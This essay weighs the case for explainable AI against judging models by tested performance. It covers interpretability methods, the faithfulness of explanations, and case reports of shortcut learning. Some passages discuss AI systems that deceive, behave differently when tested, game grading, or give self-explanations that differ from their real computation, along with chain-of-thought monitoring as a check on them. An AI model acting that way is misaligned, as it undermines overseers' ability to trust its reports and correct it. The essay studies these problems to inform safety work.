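# Why AI systems should be explainable, and whether explanation costs performance

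## What it means to explain an AI system

Explainable AI is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to show people why an AI system produces its outputs. The question arises when an output helps decide something about a person, such as a loan, a diagnosis or a prison sentence, or when a system acts with little supervision. Many researchers, regulators and developers believe that people need to know why such a system acts as it does in order to make it safe, repair it when it fails or rely on it sensibly. Others reply that the most capable systems succeed without anyone understanding them, that they should be judged by tested results, and that requiring explanations makes them less accurate. The two sides disagree partly because they mean different things by "explanation".

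### Written programs and trained models

A bank could decide loans with a traditional program, in which a programmer writes a rule that refuses anyone with more than two missed payments in the past year. When a refused applicant asks why, someone can find the answer in the code. A trained model has no such rule written into it. Its developers choose a general mathematical form with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and supply the records of thousands of past loans. A training procedure then repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make the model's predictions fit the records better. The resulting numbers work, but nobody chose any of them for a reason they could give an applicant.

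Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers need only design the training process, and almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. Anthropic writes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that the strategies its language model Claude learns "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

Developers can print out every parameter of a neural network, a model built from layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another, but a single parameter means little by itself. The network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, are not much easier to interpret. Single units, or neurons, turned out to respond to several unrelated kinds of input, although early researchers had hoped each would stand for one thing. One hypothesis is that a network represents more concepts than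 it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them, which works as long as few concepts are active at once. The method a network learns may also be unfamiliar to people. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network that learned clock-face addition using a Fourier transform, a technique for breaking signals into waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect.

A model is a black box when people can see its outputs but cannot follow how it reaches them. The usual cause is complexity, but secrecy can also be a cause. Even a simple scoring formula is a black box to a bank's customers if the vendor will not publish it.

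### Where an explanation can come from

One way to avoid the problem is to use an interpretable model, meaning one simple or structured enough that a person can follow how it reaches each output. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) sorts such models by how a person can understand them. A person can work through a short decision tree from top to bottom. An additive model, which adds up one curve per input, may be too long for that, but a person can inspect it part by part. A method such as k-nearest neighbours, which judges a case by the most similar past cases, can be understood as a procedure.

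If the bank already has a black box, it can use a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of the model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. This account may not match what the model does. The most common type of post-hoc explanation is feature attribution, which gives each input a number for how much it contributed to one prediction. Attributions are local because they concern a single case, while a global explanation describes the model's behaviour as a whole.

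Mechanistic interpretability explains a neural network by finding the internal parts and computations that produce its behaviour. One tool is the probe, a small classifier that learns to detect a concept from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the network uses it. Another tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few components from a large set. Researchers hope that each component stands for one concept. The rewriting loses some information, and a model performs worse when researchers put the rewritten activations back into it. To test whether a component does what they think, researchers change it and watch the output. For example, Anthropic asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, found the activity that stood for Texas, and replaced it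 with the activity for California. Claude then answered Sacramento instead of Austin.

Many language models write out reasoning before they answer, which is another possible source of explanation. Anyone can read this chain of thought without special tools, but whether it explains the answer is disputed. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, the evaluation organisation METR prefers to see it more as a scratchpad that helps the model with memory and planning than as a narrative of the model's reasoning.

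Researchers don't use the terms "interpretability" and "explainability" consistently. Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Transparent AI*, reserve "interpretability" for how a model works internally and "explainability" for the reasons behind a particular decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use the two words interchangeably.

### One applicant, two models

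An invented loan application shows the difference between reading a model and explaining one afterwards. The bank lends when the estimated probability of repayment is at least 70%. Its additive model has the form

g(E[y]) = b + f1(x1) + ... + fp(xp)

Here x1 to xp are the inputs, such as income and debt, and y is the outcome, 1 if the borrower repays and 0 if not. E[y] is the expected value of y, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the probability of repayment. The number b is a starting value, and each f is a curve fitted to one input during training. The link function g connects the sum to the probability. For yes-or-no outcomes it is usually the log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability of repayment. The log-odds can take any value while p stays between 0 and 1. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) gives the same formula for lending. *InterpretML* (Nori,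 Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) notes that each curve works as a lookup table, which gives a number for the applicant's value on that input. These numbers are then added up.

Beside it stands a black box that gives the same applicant the same score, with attributions from a method called SHAP.

| | Applicant | Additive model (log-odds) | Black box with SHAP (probability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | +1.5 | 0.80 |
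| Yearly income | 30,000 | +0.2 | +0.02 |
| Debt as a share of income | 45% | −0.6 | −0.07 |
| Missed payments in past year | 2 | −0.9 | −0.16 |
| Years in current job | 4 | +0.3 | +0.03 |
| Total | | 0.5, or 62% | 0.62 |

Both models lead to a refusal, and missed payments come first in both columns, but only the additive column is the model's actual computation. Its log-odds total of 0.5 converts to a probability of 1/(1 + e^−0.5), or 62%. Every applicant with two missed payments gets the same −0.9, and the model's curve for missed payments also gives the value for one, say −0.3. If this applicant had missed only one payment, the total would be 1.1, which converts to 75%, and the bank would lend.

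The SHAP column can't be used for this calculation because of how its numbers are computed. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which takes the change in the model's expected prediction when an input's value becomes known and averages that change over every order in which the inputs could become known. Suppose that learning of the missed payments first lowers the expected prediction from 0.80 to 0.68, a drop of 0.12, while learning of them last lowers it from 0.82 to 0.62, a drop of 0.20. In this black box, missed payments count for more in combination with the applicant's other circumstances. The average drop over all 24 orders is 0.16, a figure that appears nowhere in the model. It compares knowing that the applicant missed two payments with not knowing how many they missed, so the bank has to run the black box again to find out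 what one missed payment would have done.

There is a principled case for the averaging all the same. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among attributions of this additive form, only SHAP's satisfies three conditions together: the numbers add up to the output, a missing input gets zero, and an input's number never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. (Later mathematical work has proved limits on what such attributions can tell anyone.)

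LIME, an older method introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), makes many altered copies of the case and runs the black box on each. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original, and uses the model's coefficients as the attributions. If the black box is highly nonlinear even among near-identical applicants, no linear model will fit it well. The paper acknowledges this and suggests measuring the fit and showing it to the user.

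### Plausible and faithful explanations

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what actually produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Suppose the bank attaches a text generator to its black box and trains the generator on loan officers' past letters. For the applicant above, it produces a sensible paragraph about missed payments and debt. It would produce much the same paragraph if the black box had marked the applicant down because of their postcode, since nothing in the generator's training tied its sentences to the black box's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg think an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, for instance when a judge mistakes such an explanation of a reoffending prediction for the model's actual reasoning.

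To establish whether an explanation is faithful to a model, people have to intervene, for example by erasing the inputs that an attribution ranks highest and checking whether the prediction changes. Finding the explanation reasonable is not enough, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

Billa and colleagues write that interpretable models guarantee an exact explanation, whereas Jacovi and Goldberg regard "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs checking like any other. The guarantee seems sound for the four-input model above, since the sum is the whole model. It is less useful for a model with hundreds of significant inputs, which, as Ribeiro and colleagues observe, no user can be expected to understand even if every weight is visible. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. An explanation is shorter than what it explains and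 so leaves something out, and Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask whether it is faithful enough for a given task or region of inputs.

A language model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ from the computation that produced it. Anthropic's researchers found that when Claude added 36 and 59, one internal path estimated the sum and another worked out its last digit. When they asked how it had got 95, Claude described the method taught in school, carrying the one.

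A common test of chains of thought is to plant a hint to the answer in the question and check whether the model mentions it. In April 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete without being false. Working with smaller models, they took chains of thought that had failed the hint test and replaced each with three dots. In many settings more than a fifth of the answers changed, so the written reasoning had affected those answers. They also sampled repeatedly. When a hint was attributed to a professor, one model mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts nearly 90% of the time, but extra attempts hardly helped when the hint was in the question's metadata. The objection therefore accounts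 for some of the apparent unfaithfulness, but much of it remains. The percentages also depend on the grader. In *Lie to Me* (2026), overall faithfulness was 69.7% according to one automatic grader and 82.6% according to another.

### Predictive performance

The competing way to judge a model is by its predictive performance, meaning how well it does on cases it has not seen. One measure is accuracy, the share of correct answers. Another is AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose a model gives scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 to three borrowers who repaid, and 0.65 and 0.3 to two who defaulted. It scores the borrower who repaid higher in five of the six possible pairs, so its AUC is about 0.83. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged, although a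 bank that lends only at scores of 0.7 or above would then lend to nobody.

A model's high accuracy may depend on a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data for the wrong reason and fails elsewhere. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. The explanation method LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which came from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism group. The held-back posts came from the same collection, so the shortcut worked on them too.

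### Safety, debugging and trust

People want explanations for different purposes. Developers use them to debug a model, which means finding out why it fails and fixing it. An explanation need not be complete to help with this. If an attribution lists the patient's ID number among the main reasons for a diagnosis, an engineer can remove that input, retrain the model and see what changes.

Safety, meaning the prevention of serious harm, is also a concern first for developers and outside evaluators, though it affects everyone. Developers and evaluators need to know what a system might do in situations they have not tried, or what it is doing now. For the latter, researchers measure monitorability, which is how well someone reading a model's outputs and written reasoning can detect what it is doing and why. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes this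 from faithfulness. A chain of thought may omit much of what shaped an answer and still reveal a plan to deceive the user. Guan, Wang and colleagues write in *Monitoring Monitorability* that reading chains of thought is currently effective for detecting misbehaviour, but may be fragile under other training methods or further scaling.

Trust matters to users, such as a loan officer or a doctor considering a model's recommendation. The aim is appropriate reliance rather than more trust, which means accepting the system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A loan applicant, who is affected by the decision but does not use the system, needs a reason they can contest or act on. Ramachandram and colleagues cite research in which laypeople's trust tracked how faithful an explanation was, while experts' trust tracked how well it agreed with what they already believed.

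An explanation can serve one purpose and fail at another. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it, but a developer looking for a fault would learn nothing from the highlights about how the model works. Conversely, a diagram of a network's internal computations might lead an engineer to a fault but be useless to a person refused a loan.

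Case reports and experiments with planted faults provide evidence about debugging, and about safety to the extent that the faults resemble dangerous ones. Investigations of language models provide evidence mainly about safety. Studying whether people rely on a system appropriately requires experiments that measure users' decisions. Surveys and laws record what people ask for, whether or not it helps them. Benchmarks and mathematical results mostly concern how much predictive performance is lost by requiring explanation, and tests of whether accurate models have learned causes concern how far performance can substitute for explanation.

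## The case for explanation and the case for judging AI by its results

A test compares a system's outputs with a standard that someone has written down, so it can find only the failures that the standard covers. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, built a general argument for explanation on that limit. It runs roughly as follows:

- Premise 1: For many tasks, people cannot state everything they want from a system or list every situation in which it might fail.
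- Premise 2: Nobody can test a system against a requirement that nobody has stated.
- Premise 3: Someone who sees why a system produces its outputs can notice that it breaks a requirement, even one missing from the list.
- Conclusion: For those tasks, people need explanations as well as tests.

Doshi-Velez and Kim call a goal "incomplete" when people cannot fully state it, and they distinguish this from uncertainty. Engineers may get only a rough position for a missile from several sensors, but they can calculate how rough it is. They cannot do the same for an incomplete goal, because nobody knows what it leaves out. A bank may want a fair loan model without being able to define fairness. Even if it protects particular groups by rule, the data may contain a bias it never considered. A clinical system may be very good at choosing treatments that control cholesterol while ignoring whether patients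 will keep taking them. No list could cover every situation in which a self-driving car should be tested.

The argument does not apply to every system. Doshi-Velez and Kim exempt systems whose errors have no significant consequences, and those studied and validated so well in real use that people trust them despite some imperfection. Their examples are advertising servers, postcode sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. They exempt collision avoidance even though an error could kill everyone on board, so high stakes alone do not make explanation necessary. A long record on a well-understood problem can remove the need for it. Defenders of black boxes can accept this and argue only about how long the record has to be.

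The step from incomplete goals to explanations is the weakest part of the argument. It assumes that the explanation is faithful and that its reader would recognise a problem nobody had listed. Doshi-Velez and Kim claim only that explanations are one way to make gaps in the goals visible.

### Several demands under one name

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, agrees that people ask for interpretability when a test score doesn't measure what matters in use. He objects that the word covers several demands, which may have little to do with each other. People want to trust a model, to learn about causes from it, to know whether it will work in new conditions, to get more information than the prediction alone, or to check that it is fair.

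Some of these do not require explanation. Lipton points out that if trust means confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy. Trust might instead mean being comfortable handing over control, and then it matters which cases the model gets wrong. Nothing is lost by handing control to a model that fails only where people also fail, but a model that fails on cases people find easy still needs a supervisor, even if it is more accurate overall. Anyone can check this by comparing the model's errors with people's, without examining how the model works.

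Accuracy helps less with the other demands. A model that forecasts crime may predict police records very well, but the records partly reflect where officers were sent in the past, and officers who follow the forecasts will go back to the same places. With credit scores, a borrower can improve their debt ratio by requesting a higher credit limit and spending the same as before. This doesn't make them any more able to repay. Anyone who can read the scoring formula, including the borrower, can see this weakness.

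Maya Krishnan takes the objection further in *Against Interpretability* (2020), arguing that people want interpretability as a means to other ends, such as avoiding discrimination, and can often reach those ends in other ways. A bank, for example, can check for discrimination by comparing its refusal rates across groups. Lipton likewise suggests that better performance measures could close some of the gap between what a model optimises and what people want. I think this is right when someone can name the harm. It doesn't answer Doshi-Velez and Kim's concern about harms that nobody has thought of, although they have to show that explanations would reveal those harms.

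### Deception and the limits of outside testing

Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay of April 2025, makes a narrower argument about the most capable AI systems. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, and he means mainly mechanistic interpretability. His argument has this form:

- Premise 1: Developers grow these models more than they build them.
- Premise 2: Training could therefore produce a model that deceives people, and such a model's behaviour is poor evidence of whether it is deceptive.
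- Premise 3: An examination of the model's internal workings could reveal what its behaviour hides.
- Conclusion: People should be able to make such examinations before they deploy very powerful models.

Amodei compares testing a model for deception by talking to it with asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answers may tell you something, but you would not rely on them. More tests of a self-driving car steadily reduce the risk of a surprise, even though the list of driving situations is endless. But a thousand more tests of the same kind may add nothing when a model is deceptive, since it could pass them all for the wrong reason.

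He also argues that people cannot set limits on a model's errors without seeing inside it. His main example is the jailbreak, a prompt that tricks a model into giving help it is supposed to refuse. At present, people can discover a jailbreak only by trying prompts.

Testing can put a statistical upper limit on a system's failure rate. Suppose a system passes 10,000 independent tests, drawn at random from the situations in which people will use it. If its true failure rate were 3 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − 0.0003)^10,000, or about 5%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.03%. That may be enough for a postcode reader, but a system that handles a million requests a day could still fail almost 300 times a day. The calculation also does not apply when users search for failures on purpose, because their requests are no longer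 a random draw.

In April 2025 Amodei wrote that nobody had solid evidence of AI models deceiving people or seeking power in truly real-world scenarios, only experiments with somewhat artificial training and some behaviour that looked like cheating on tests. He attributed this partly to opacity, because researchers could not detect deceptive thinking inside a model. Since that is possible, the absence of evidence counts for very little in either direction. Amodei says he can sympathise both with people who find the theoretical arguments for the risk compelling and with those who find them laughable.

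Amodei's claim that looking inside models would work was mostly a forecast when he made it. Anthropic's researchers had found more than 30 million features, or internal patterns that stand for concepts, in a medium-sized model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more, so they had found perhaps 3% of them. He bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced models within five to ten years, but worried that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The essay gives no figure for "reliably" or "most", so it will be hard to agree whether the company has met the target. Laboratories have also changed some of their priorities since then.

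Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability research at Google DeepMind, rejected the more ambitious version of this hope in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He does not think testing behaviour is reliable either, and sees interpretability as one useful layer of defence among several. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott's more basic doubt, in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), is that a complex system may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp, in which case better tools will not produce one.

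Hendrycks and Hiscott may well be right about complete explanations, but an engineer who only wants to stop a diagnostic model from using patient ID numbers does not need a complete explanation. Ruling out deception is much harder, because the mechanism behind it could be in a part of the model that researchers have not explained.

Amodei has a reply to Nanda that holds even if researchers understand a model only partially. He compares interpretability to a hidden test set. Training may teach a model to appear well behaved, so researchers want evidence that training has not influenced. For the same reason, he advises against training models on the results of such examinations, or consulting those results too often during one training run. An independent check can be valuable even if it often misses problems, provided nobody treats a clean result as proof. This argument supports interpretability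 research much more strongly than it supports a rule that developers must explain a model before they release it. Amodei opposed such a rule at that stage because it was not clear what a law should require companies to do. He preferred to require them to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability.

### Breiman's two cultures

The classic argument for judging models by their results comes from statistics. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, divided the profession into two cultures. Members of the "data modeling" culture assume that some fairly simple random process produced their data, estimate its parameters and read off conclusions about the world. Members of the "algorithmic modeling" culture treat the process as unknown and look for any function that predicts new cases well. Leo Breiman put 98% of statisticians in the data modelling culture. He had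 spent thirteen years as a consultant before joining the statistics department at Berkeley, and he thought the majority was wrong. His case is roughly this:

- Premise 1: Predictions on new cases are the best check of how well a model captures the process behind the data.
- Premise 2: The models that predict best are usually too complex to follow.
- Premise 3: If a model predicts badly, what people read off it may be false, however easy it is to read.
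- Conclusion: Choose the most accurate model first, and then try to find out why it works.

To show that accuracy conflicts with simplicity, he compared single decision trees with random forests, which combine the votes of many trees grown with some randomness. He gave trees an A+ for interpretability and forests an F. The forest made fewer errors on all ten datasets. The error rate fell from 12.4% to 3.4% for recognising letters and from 5.9% to 2.9% for breast cancer, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% for diabetes. A single tree is just one kind of interpretable model, and Cynthia Rudin has since argued that the trade-off is largely a myth.

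A hepatitis dataset best shows why Breiman distrusted readable models. It covered 155 patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 variables for each. Predicting that everyone survives gives a baseline error rate of 20.6%. Logistic regression, a weighted formula of the kind doctors know how to read, lowered this only to 17.4%, while a random forest reached 12.3%. The regression gave most importance to variables 7 and 11, but a regression using just those two had an error rate of 22.9%, worse than the baseline. To find which variables mattered most in the forest, Breiman shuffled the values of each one in turn and measured how much the forest's errors increased. Variables 12 and 17 stood out, and a forest using either one alone had an error rate of 14.3%. A doctor who understood the regression formula would therefore still have drawn the wrong conclusion about the disease.

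The same example weakens the idea that accuracy requires complexity. Breiman also fitted a logistic regression to variable 12 alone, and its error rate was 15.7%, lower than that of the regression with all 19 variables. The full forest did better still, but only by about five of the 155 patients. The forest was valuable partly because it showed which variable to use in the simple model.

Breiman, then, was not opposed to understanding. "The goal is not interpretability, but accurate information", he wrote, and his shuffling procedure is a post-hoc explanation. He was more relaxed about what clients should be told. In his reply to commentators, he recalled a computer scientist who picked stocks with large neural networks and explained them to clients by fitting simple trees to the networks' inputs and outputs. "Keeps them happy!", the computer scientist said. Breiman commented that interpretability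 is a secondary goal that "can be finessed". Jacovi and Goldberg would presumably ask how closely the trees matched the networks.

The journal printed several replies, and the statistician David Cox's is the most damaging. Cox accepted that a black box may be best for real-time flood forecasting, where tomorrow resembles the data. But people often want predictions about conditions unlike any in the data, such as how many fewer Americans would get cancer each year if doctors cut their use of X-rays by a tenth. Nobody can hold back a test set for that. Breiman agreed that a model built on scientific knowledge and common sense is reasonable in such cases, and objected only to using models of this kind everywhere. (Whether prediction under changed conditions requires knowledge of causes is a separate dispute.)

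Bruce Hoadley, who worked for the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac, added that a good test result does not guarantee good results later, because conditions change. Breiman agreed again, and recommended rebuilding the model with data from the new conditions. That is sensible advice if the failures show up quickly and the user can tolerate them. In Hoadley's example, the model predicts serious late payment over the next six months, so a lender might have to wait half a year to learn that the predictions were wrong.

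Grote and Buchholz argue in *Shaking up the dogma* that a trade-off exists only if people cannot have both things they want and neither choice is clearly better. These conditions sometimes fail once someone specifies where and for what purpose they will use a model. For example, the statistician Bradley Efron wrote in his reply to Breiman that the post office is happy with any method that reads handwritten addresses correctly, so it gives up nothing it wants by choosing the black box. The hepatitis researchers wanted to understand the disease as well as predict deaths, so a prediction alone gave them only part of what they wanted.

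### Drugs, radiologists and telescopes

Medicine seems to offer a precedent for trusting things nobody can explain. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that they still prescribe lithium for mood disorders without knowing for certain why it helps. London concedes, in a passage that Grote and Buchholz quote, that powerful machine learning gains its accuracy by giving up access to "the knowledge within the machine". He thinks evidence that a system works should matter more in medicine than an explanation of how it works.

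The analogy with drugs shows that responsible people do not always demand mechanisms, but doctors trust drugs largely because of how researchers test them. Researchers give a fixed substance to some patients and not to others, at random, and then measure something the patients care about, such as survival. A model that has only scored well on stored images has not passed a test like that. Developers may also update the model every few months, whereas a drug like aspirin stays the same. Some supporters of medical AI do not want it to face the same trials. In the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*, the physician David Naylor includes "the belief that we need randomized trials for everything" among the forces slowing adoption. He argues that most of these systems resemble diagnostic tests, which need careful validation and an assessment of their impact instead. He may be right,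 but then the precedent of drugs no longer justifies trusting these systems.

In the same article, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, writes a "2" on a piece of paper and asks what makes it a two. Whatever features people name, he says, he can show them a two that has none of them. Radiologists have the same difficulty explaining how they read a scan, so he sees no reason to hold a network to a higher standard. Hinton told *Wired* in 2018 that it would be a "complete disaster" if regulators insisted on explanations, and that they should regulate AI systems based on how they perform.

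Lipton agrees that people are not transparent in any of the ways researchers ask models to be. He adds that the reasons people give can mislead, as when a college attributes admissions decisions to "leadership" and the word hides discrimination. This is a reason to doubt human explanations, but it doesn't make a machine's errors acceptable. Patients and hospitals have much more experience with how radiologists fail than with how neural networks fail, and a network may misread an image because of changes no person would see.

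Hinton's concerns now extend well beyond diagnosis. In an interview with the American programme *Firing Line*, translated into Chinese in 观察者网's *中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多* (2026), he says that we do not really know what knowledge a neural network has taken from its data, although we can find out something about it. He used to think that superintelligence was ten or twenty years away. After talking to people inside the large technology companies, he thinks it may come within a few years, and that nobody knows how to control it. He wants the public to demand regulation. This is compatible with what he said in 2018, because it is possible to regulate a system without requiring it to explain itself. But his earlier argument relied on being able to measure how well a system performs a defined task, and staying under human control is not a defined task like reading a scan.

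*In Defense of the Black Box* (2019), by the materials scientist Elizabeth Holm, gives practical conditions for using a black box. She considers it reasonable when a wrong answer does little harm compared with the value of a right one, as in advertising, or when the black box gives the best results available. She also values black boxes as a source of ideas for researchers to follow up. The first condition is hard to dispute, but the second is open to argument, since someone has to decide which results to count.

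Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021) supply the philosophical principle behind many of these examples, which is that people are justified in believing an AI system's results if a reliable process produces them, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. On this view, called computational reliabilism, nobody needs to understand the inside of the system. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, defend a version of it using the Event Horizon Telescope, which combines radio dishes around the world. Its results are unusually hard to check because its sparse data fit many very different images of a black hole, and nobody can travel to one to see whether a picture is right. Astronomers would like to use machine learning because they are falling behind; an image released in 2024 used data from 2018.

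Doboszewski and Elder conclude that astronomers can trust an opaque method only where other methods provide independent checks on its results. Where those checks exist, they see little need for explainable methods. They are less comfortable with the simulations of hot gas around the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, because modellers do not fully understand why these succeed or fail, and a machine-learning method that relies on them inherits the problem. Relying on independent checks suits the telescope, but it is less help with a language model whose work nobody has another way to check. Working most of the time is also a poor standard where a single failure would be a disaster.

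### Where the disagreement lies

Much of this dispute is about testing. Someone who trusts the tests for a particular system has little reason to insist on an explanation for the sake of safety. Others have little reason to be impressed by a good score, because they doubt that the test cases match those the system will meet, think the test measures the wrong outcome, or suspect that the system might behave differently during testing. Below is my rough assessment of some of the examples.

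| System | Do the tests resemble use? | Is the measured outcome the one that matters? | Might the system act differently when tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode reader | Yes | Yes | No |
| Flood forecaster | Mostly, until the river or climate changes | Yes | No |
| Loan model | Until the economy or borrowers' behaviour changes | For repayment, but not for fairness | No |
| Crime forecaster | Less so once police act on the forecasts | No, if it measures recorded crime | No |
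| Capable language-model agent | Only in part, because users set the tasks | Often not | Possibly |

Explanation can help when a system's tests differ from the conditions of its use, but developers can also collect newer data, run trials where the system will work, and watch it after release. An explanation is most useful before those results come in, or when waiting for them would be dangerous. It might show that a model depends on something that is about to change.

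A badly chosen outcome is harder to deal with, because more testing just measures the wrong thing more precisely. Better measures help once someone has noticed the mistake. The problem also affects the training of language models. In *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) reports a warning from Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI with human feedback. Christiano fears that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

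The biggest difference between the current debate and Breiman's is that a system might behave differently during testing. Neither a random forest nor a drug can detect that it is being tested. If a model can, its test record is weak evidence of what it will do elsewhere, and computational reliabilism has much less evidence to draw on. Amodei's argument is strongest here, but it depends on tools that can find deception inside a model, and Nanda, who builds such tools, does not expect them to do so reliably.

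## Case reports of faults found in prediction models

Doshi-Velez and Kim's argument assumes that someone who sees how a model works will notice a fault nobody had thought to test for. Case reports are the most direct evidence that this happens. The models below all did well on cases held back from training. Their faults were accidental, unlike the one Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately created by training a classifier to tell huskies from wolves by the snow in the picture.

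### Asthma and pneumonia

Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, wanted to identify pneumonia patients who could safely recover at home, which costs less than a hospital stay and is usually more comfortable. They used the records of 14,199 inpatients at 78 hospitals. They trained models with eight methods on 9,847 of these cases, using 46 facts about each patient on admission, such as age, temperature and whether the patient had asthma. They then tested how well the models predicted death in hospital for the other 4,352. Among the roughly 30% of patients each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% died, compared with about 11% of all patients.

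One of the methods described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) produced if-then rules that people could read. One rule gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk of dying, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The rule fit the data because of confounding, since the treatment patients received distorted the relation between asthma and death.

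To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that 20% of asthmatics with pneumonia would die under ordinary care, compared with 11% of other patients. Doctors know about the danger and send asthmatics straight to intensive care, where only 5% die. The records therefore show a death rate of 5% for asthmatics and 11% for everyone else. A model given data on asthma but not on treatment will correctly predict that asthmatics are more likely to survive. If a hospital then uses this prediction to send asthmatics home, they lose the intensive care that kept them alive, and at least 20% of them may die. Testing the model on held-back cases would not reveal the danger, and the rule that asthma lowers risk would even improve its score, because the asthmatics in those cases also received intensive care.

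The most accurate models in the project were neural networks. On one pneumonia dataset a network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, although on the 14,199 patients its lead was only about 0.02. Caruana and colleagues write that the networks had "certainly" learned the asthma pattern too, but they describe no test of this. They also say that the asthma problem was fixable, for example by removing that input or retraining without asthmatics. The researchers decided not to use the networks on patients because they couldn't tell what else a network had learned. Pregnant women, for instance, might also get more intensive treatment, and a network might learn that pregnancy was protective. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had learned the same asthma pattern but let them change the weight by hand.

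Caruana and colleagues later returned to the same patients with an additive model that also had ten terms for pairs of inputs. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests. The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk, and anyone looking at the graphs could see it. The terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, which the original project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause but wanted to investigate before changing these terms. An odd shape in the heart rate graph led them to discover that the dataset contained no recorded rates between 40 and 120. The database used zero for any value that was normal or missing.

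They proposed deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raised the predicted risk. Reading the model helped them find the fault but not the right value, because the data contained no asthmatics whom doctors had treated at home. Deleting an input and retraining may not fix the fault, since a model could recover part of the pattern from related inputs such as wheezing.

The researchers also knew about the underlying problem from thinking about how the data had been collected, without reading any rules. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, warned that a model trained only on inpatients relies on the assumption that patients with a low death rate in hospital would do no worse at home. They planned to check their chosen model on data that included outpatients. The warning applied equally to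 the neural networks, but it didn't identify which patients were in danger, as the rule about asthmatics did.

### The horse and the copyright tag

The second case comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network and the other used Fisher vectors, an older way of summarising the patterns in an image. Both had excellent test accuracy on categories that included horses.

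Lapuschkin and colleagues used a form of feature attribution that divides a model's output score among the pixels and shows the result as a heatmap. The heatmap highlighted the horse and its rider for the neural network, but for the Fisher vector classifier it highlighted the lower left corner of the picture, where a line of text named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, which was distinctive of that category. The pictures held back for testing came from the same collection, so the classifier was marked correct for recognising the tag instead of the horse.

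Lapuschkin and colleagues backed up the heatmap, which alone would have been weak evidence, by editing the pictures. Cutting out the tag made the Fisher vector classifier much less confident that the picture showed a horse, but hardly changed the neural network's output. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's output changed from car to horse. The obvious repair is to crop out the tags and retrain.

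Such a model is often called a Clever Hans predictor, after Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading the questioner's face (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024).

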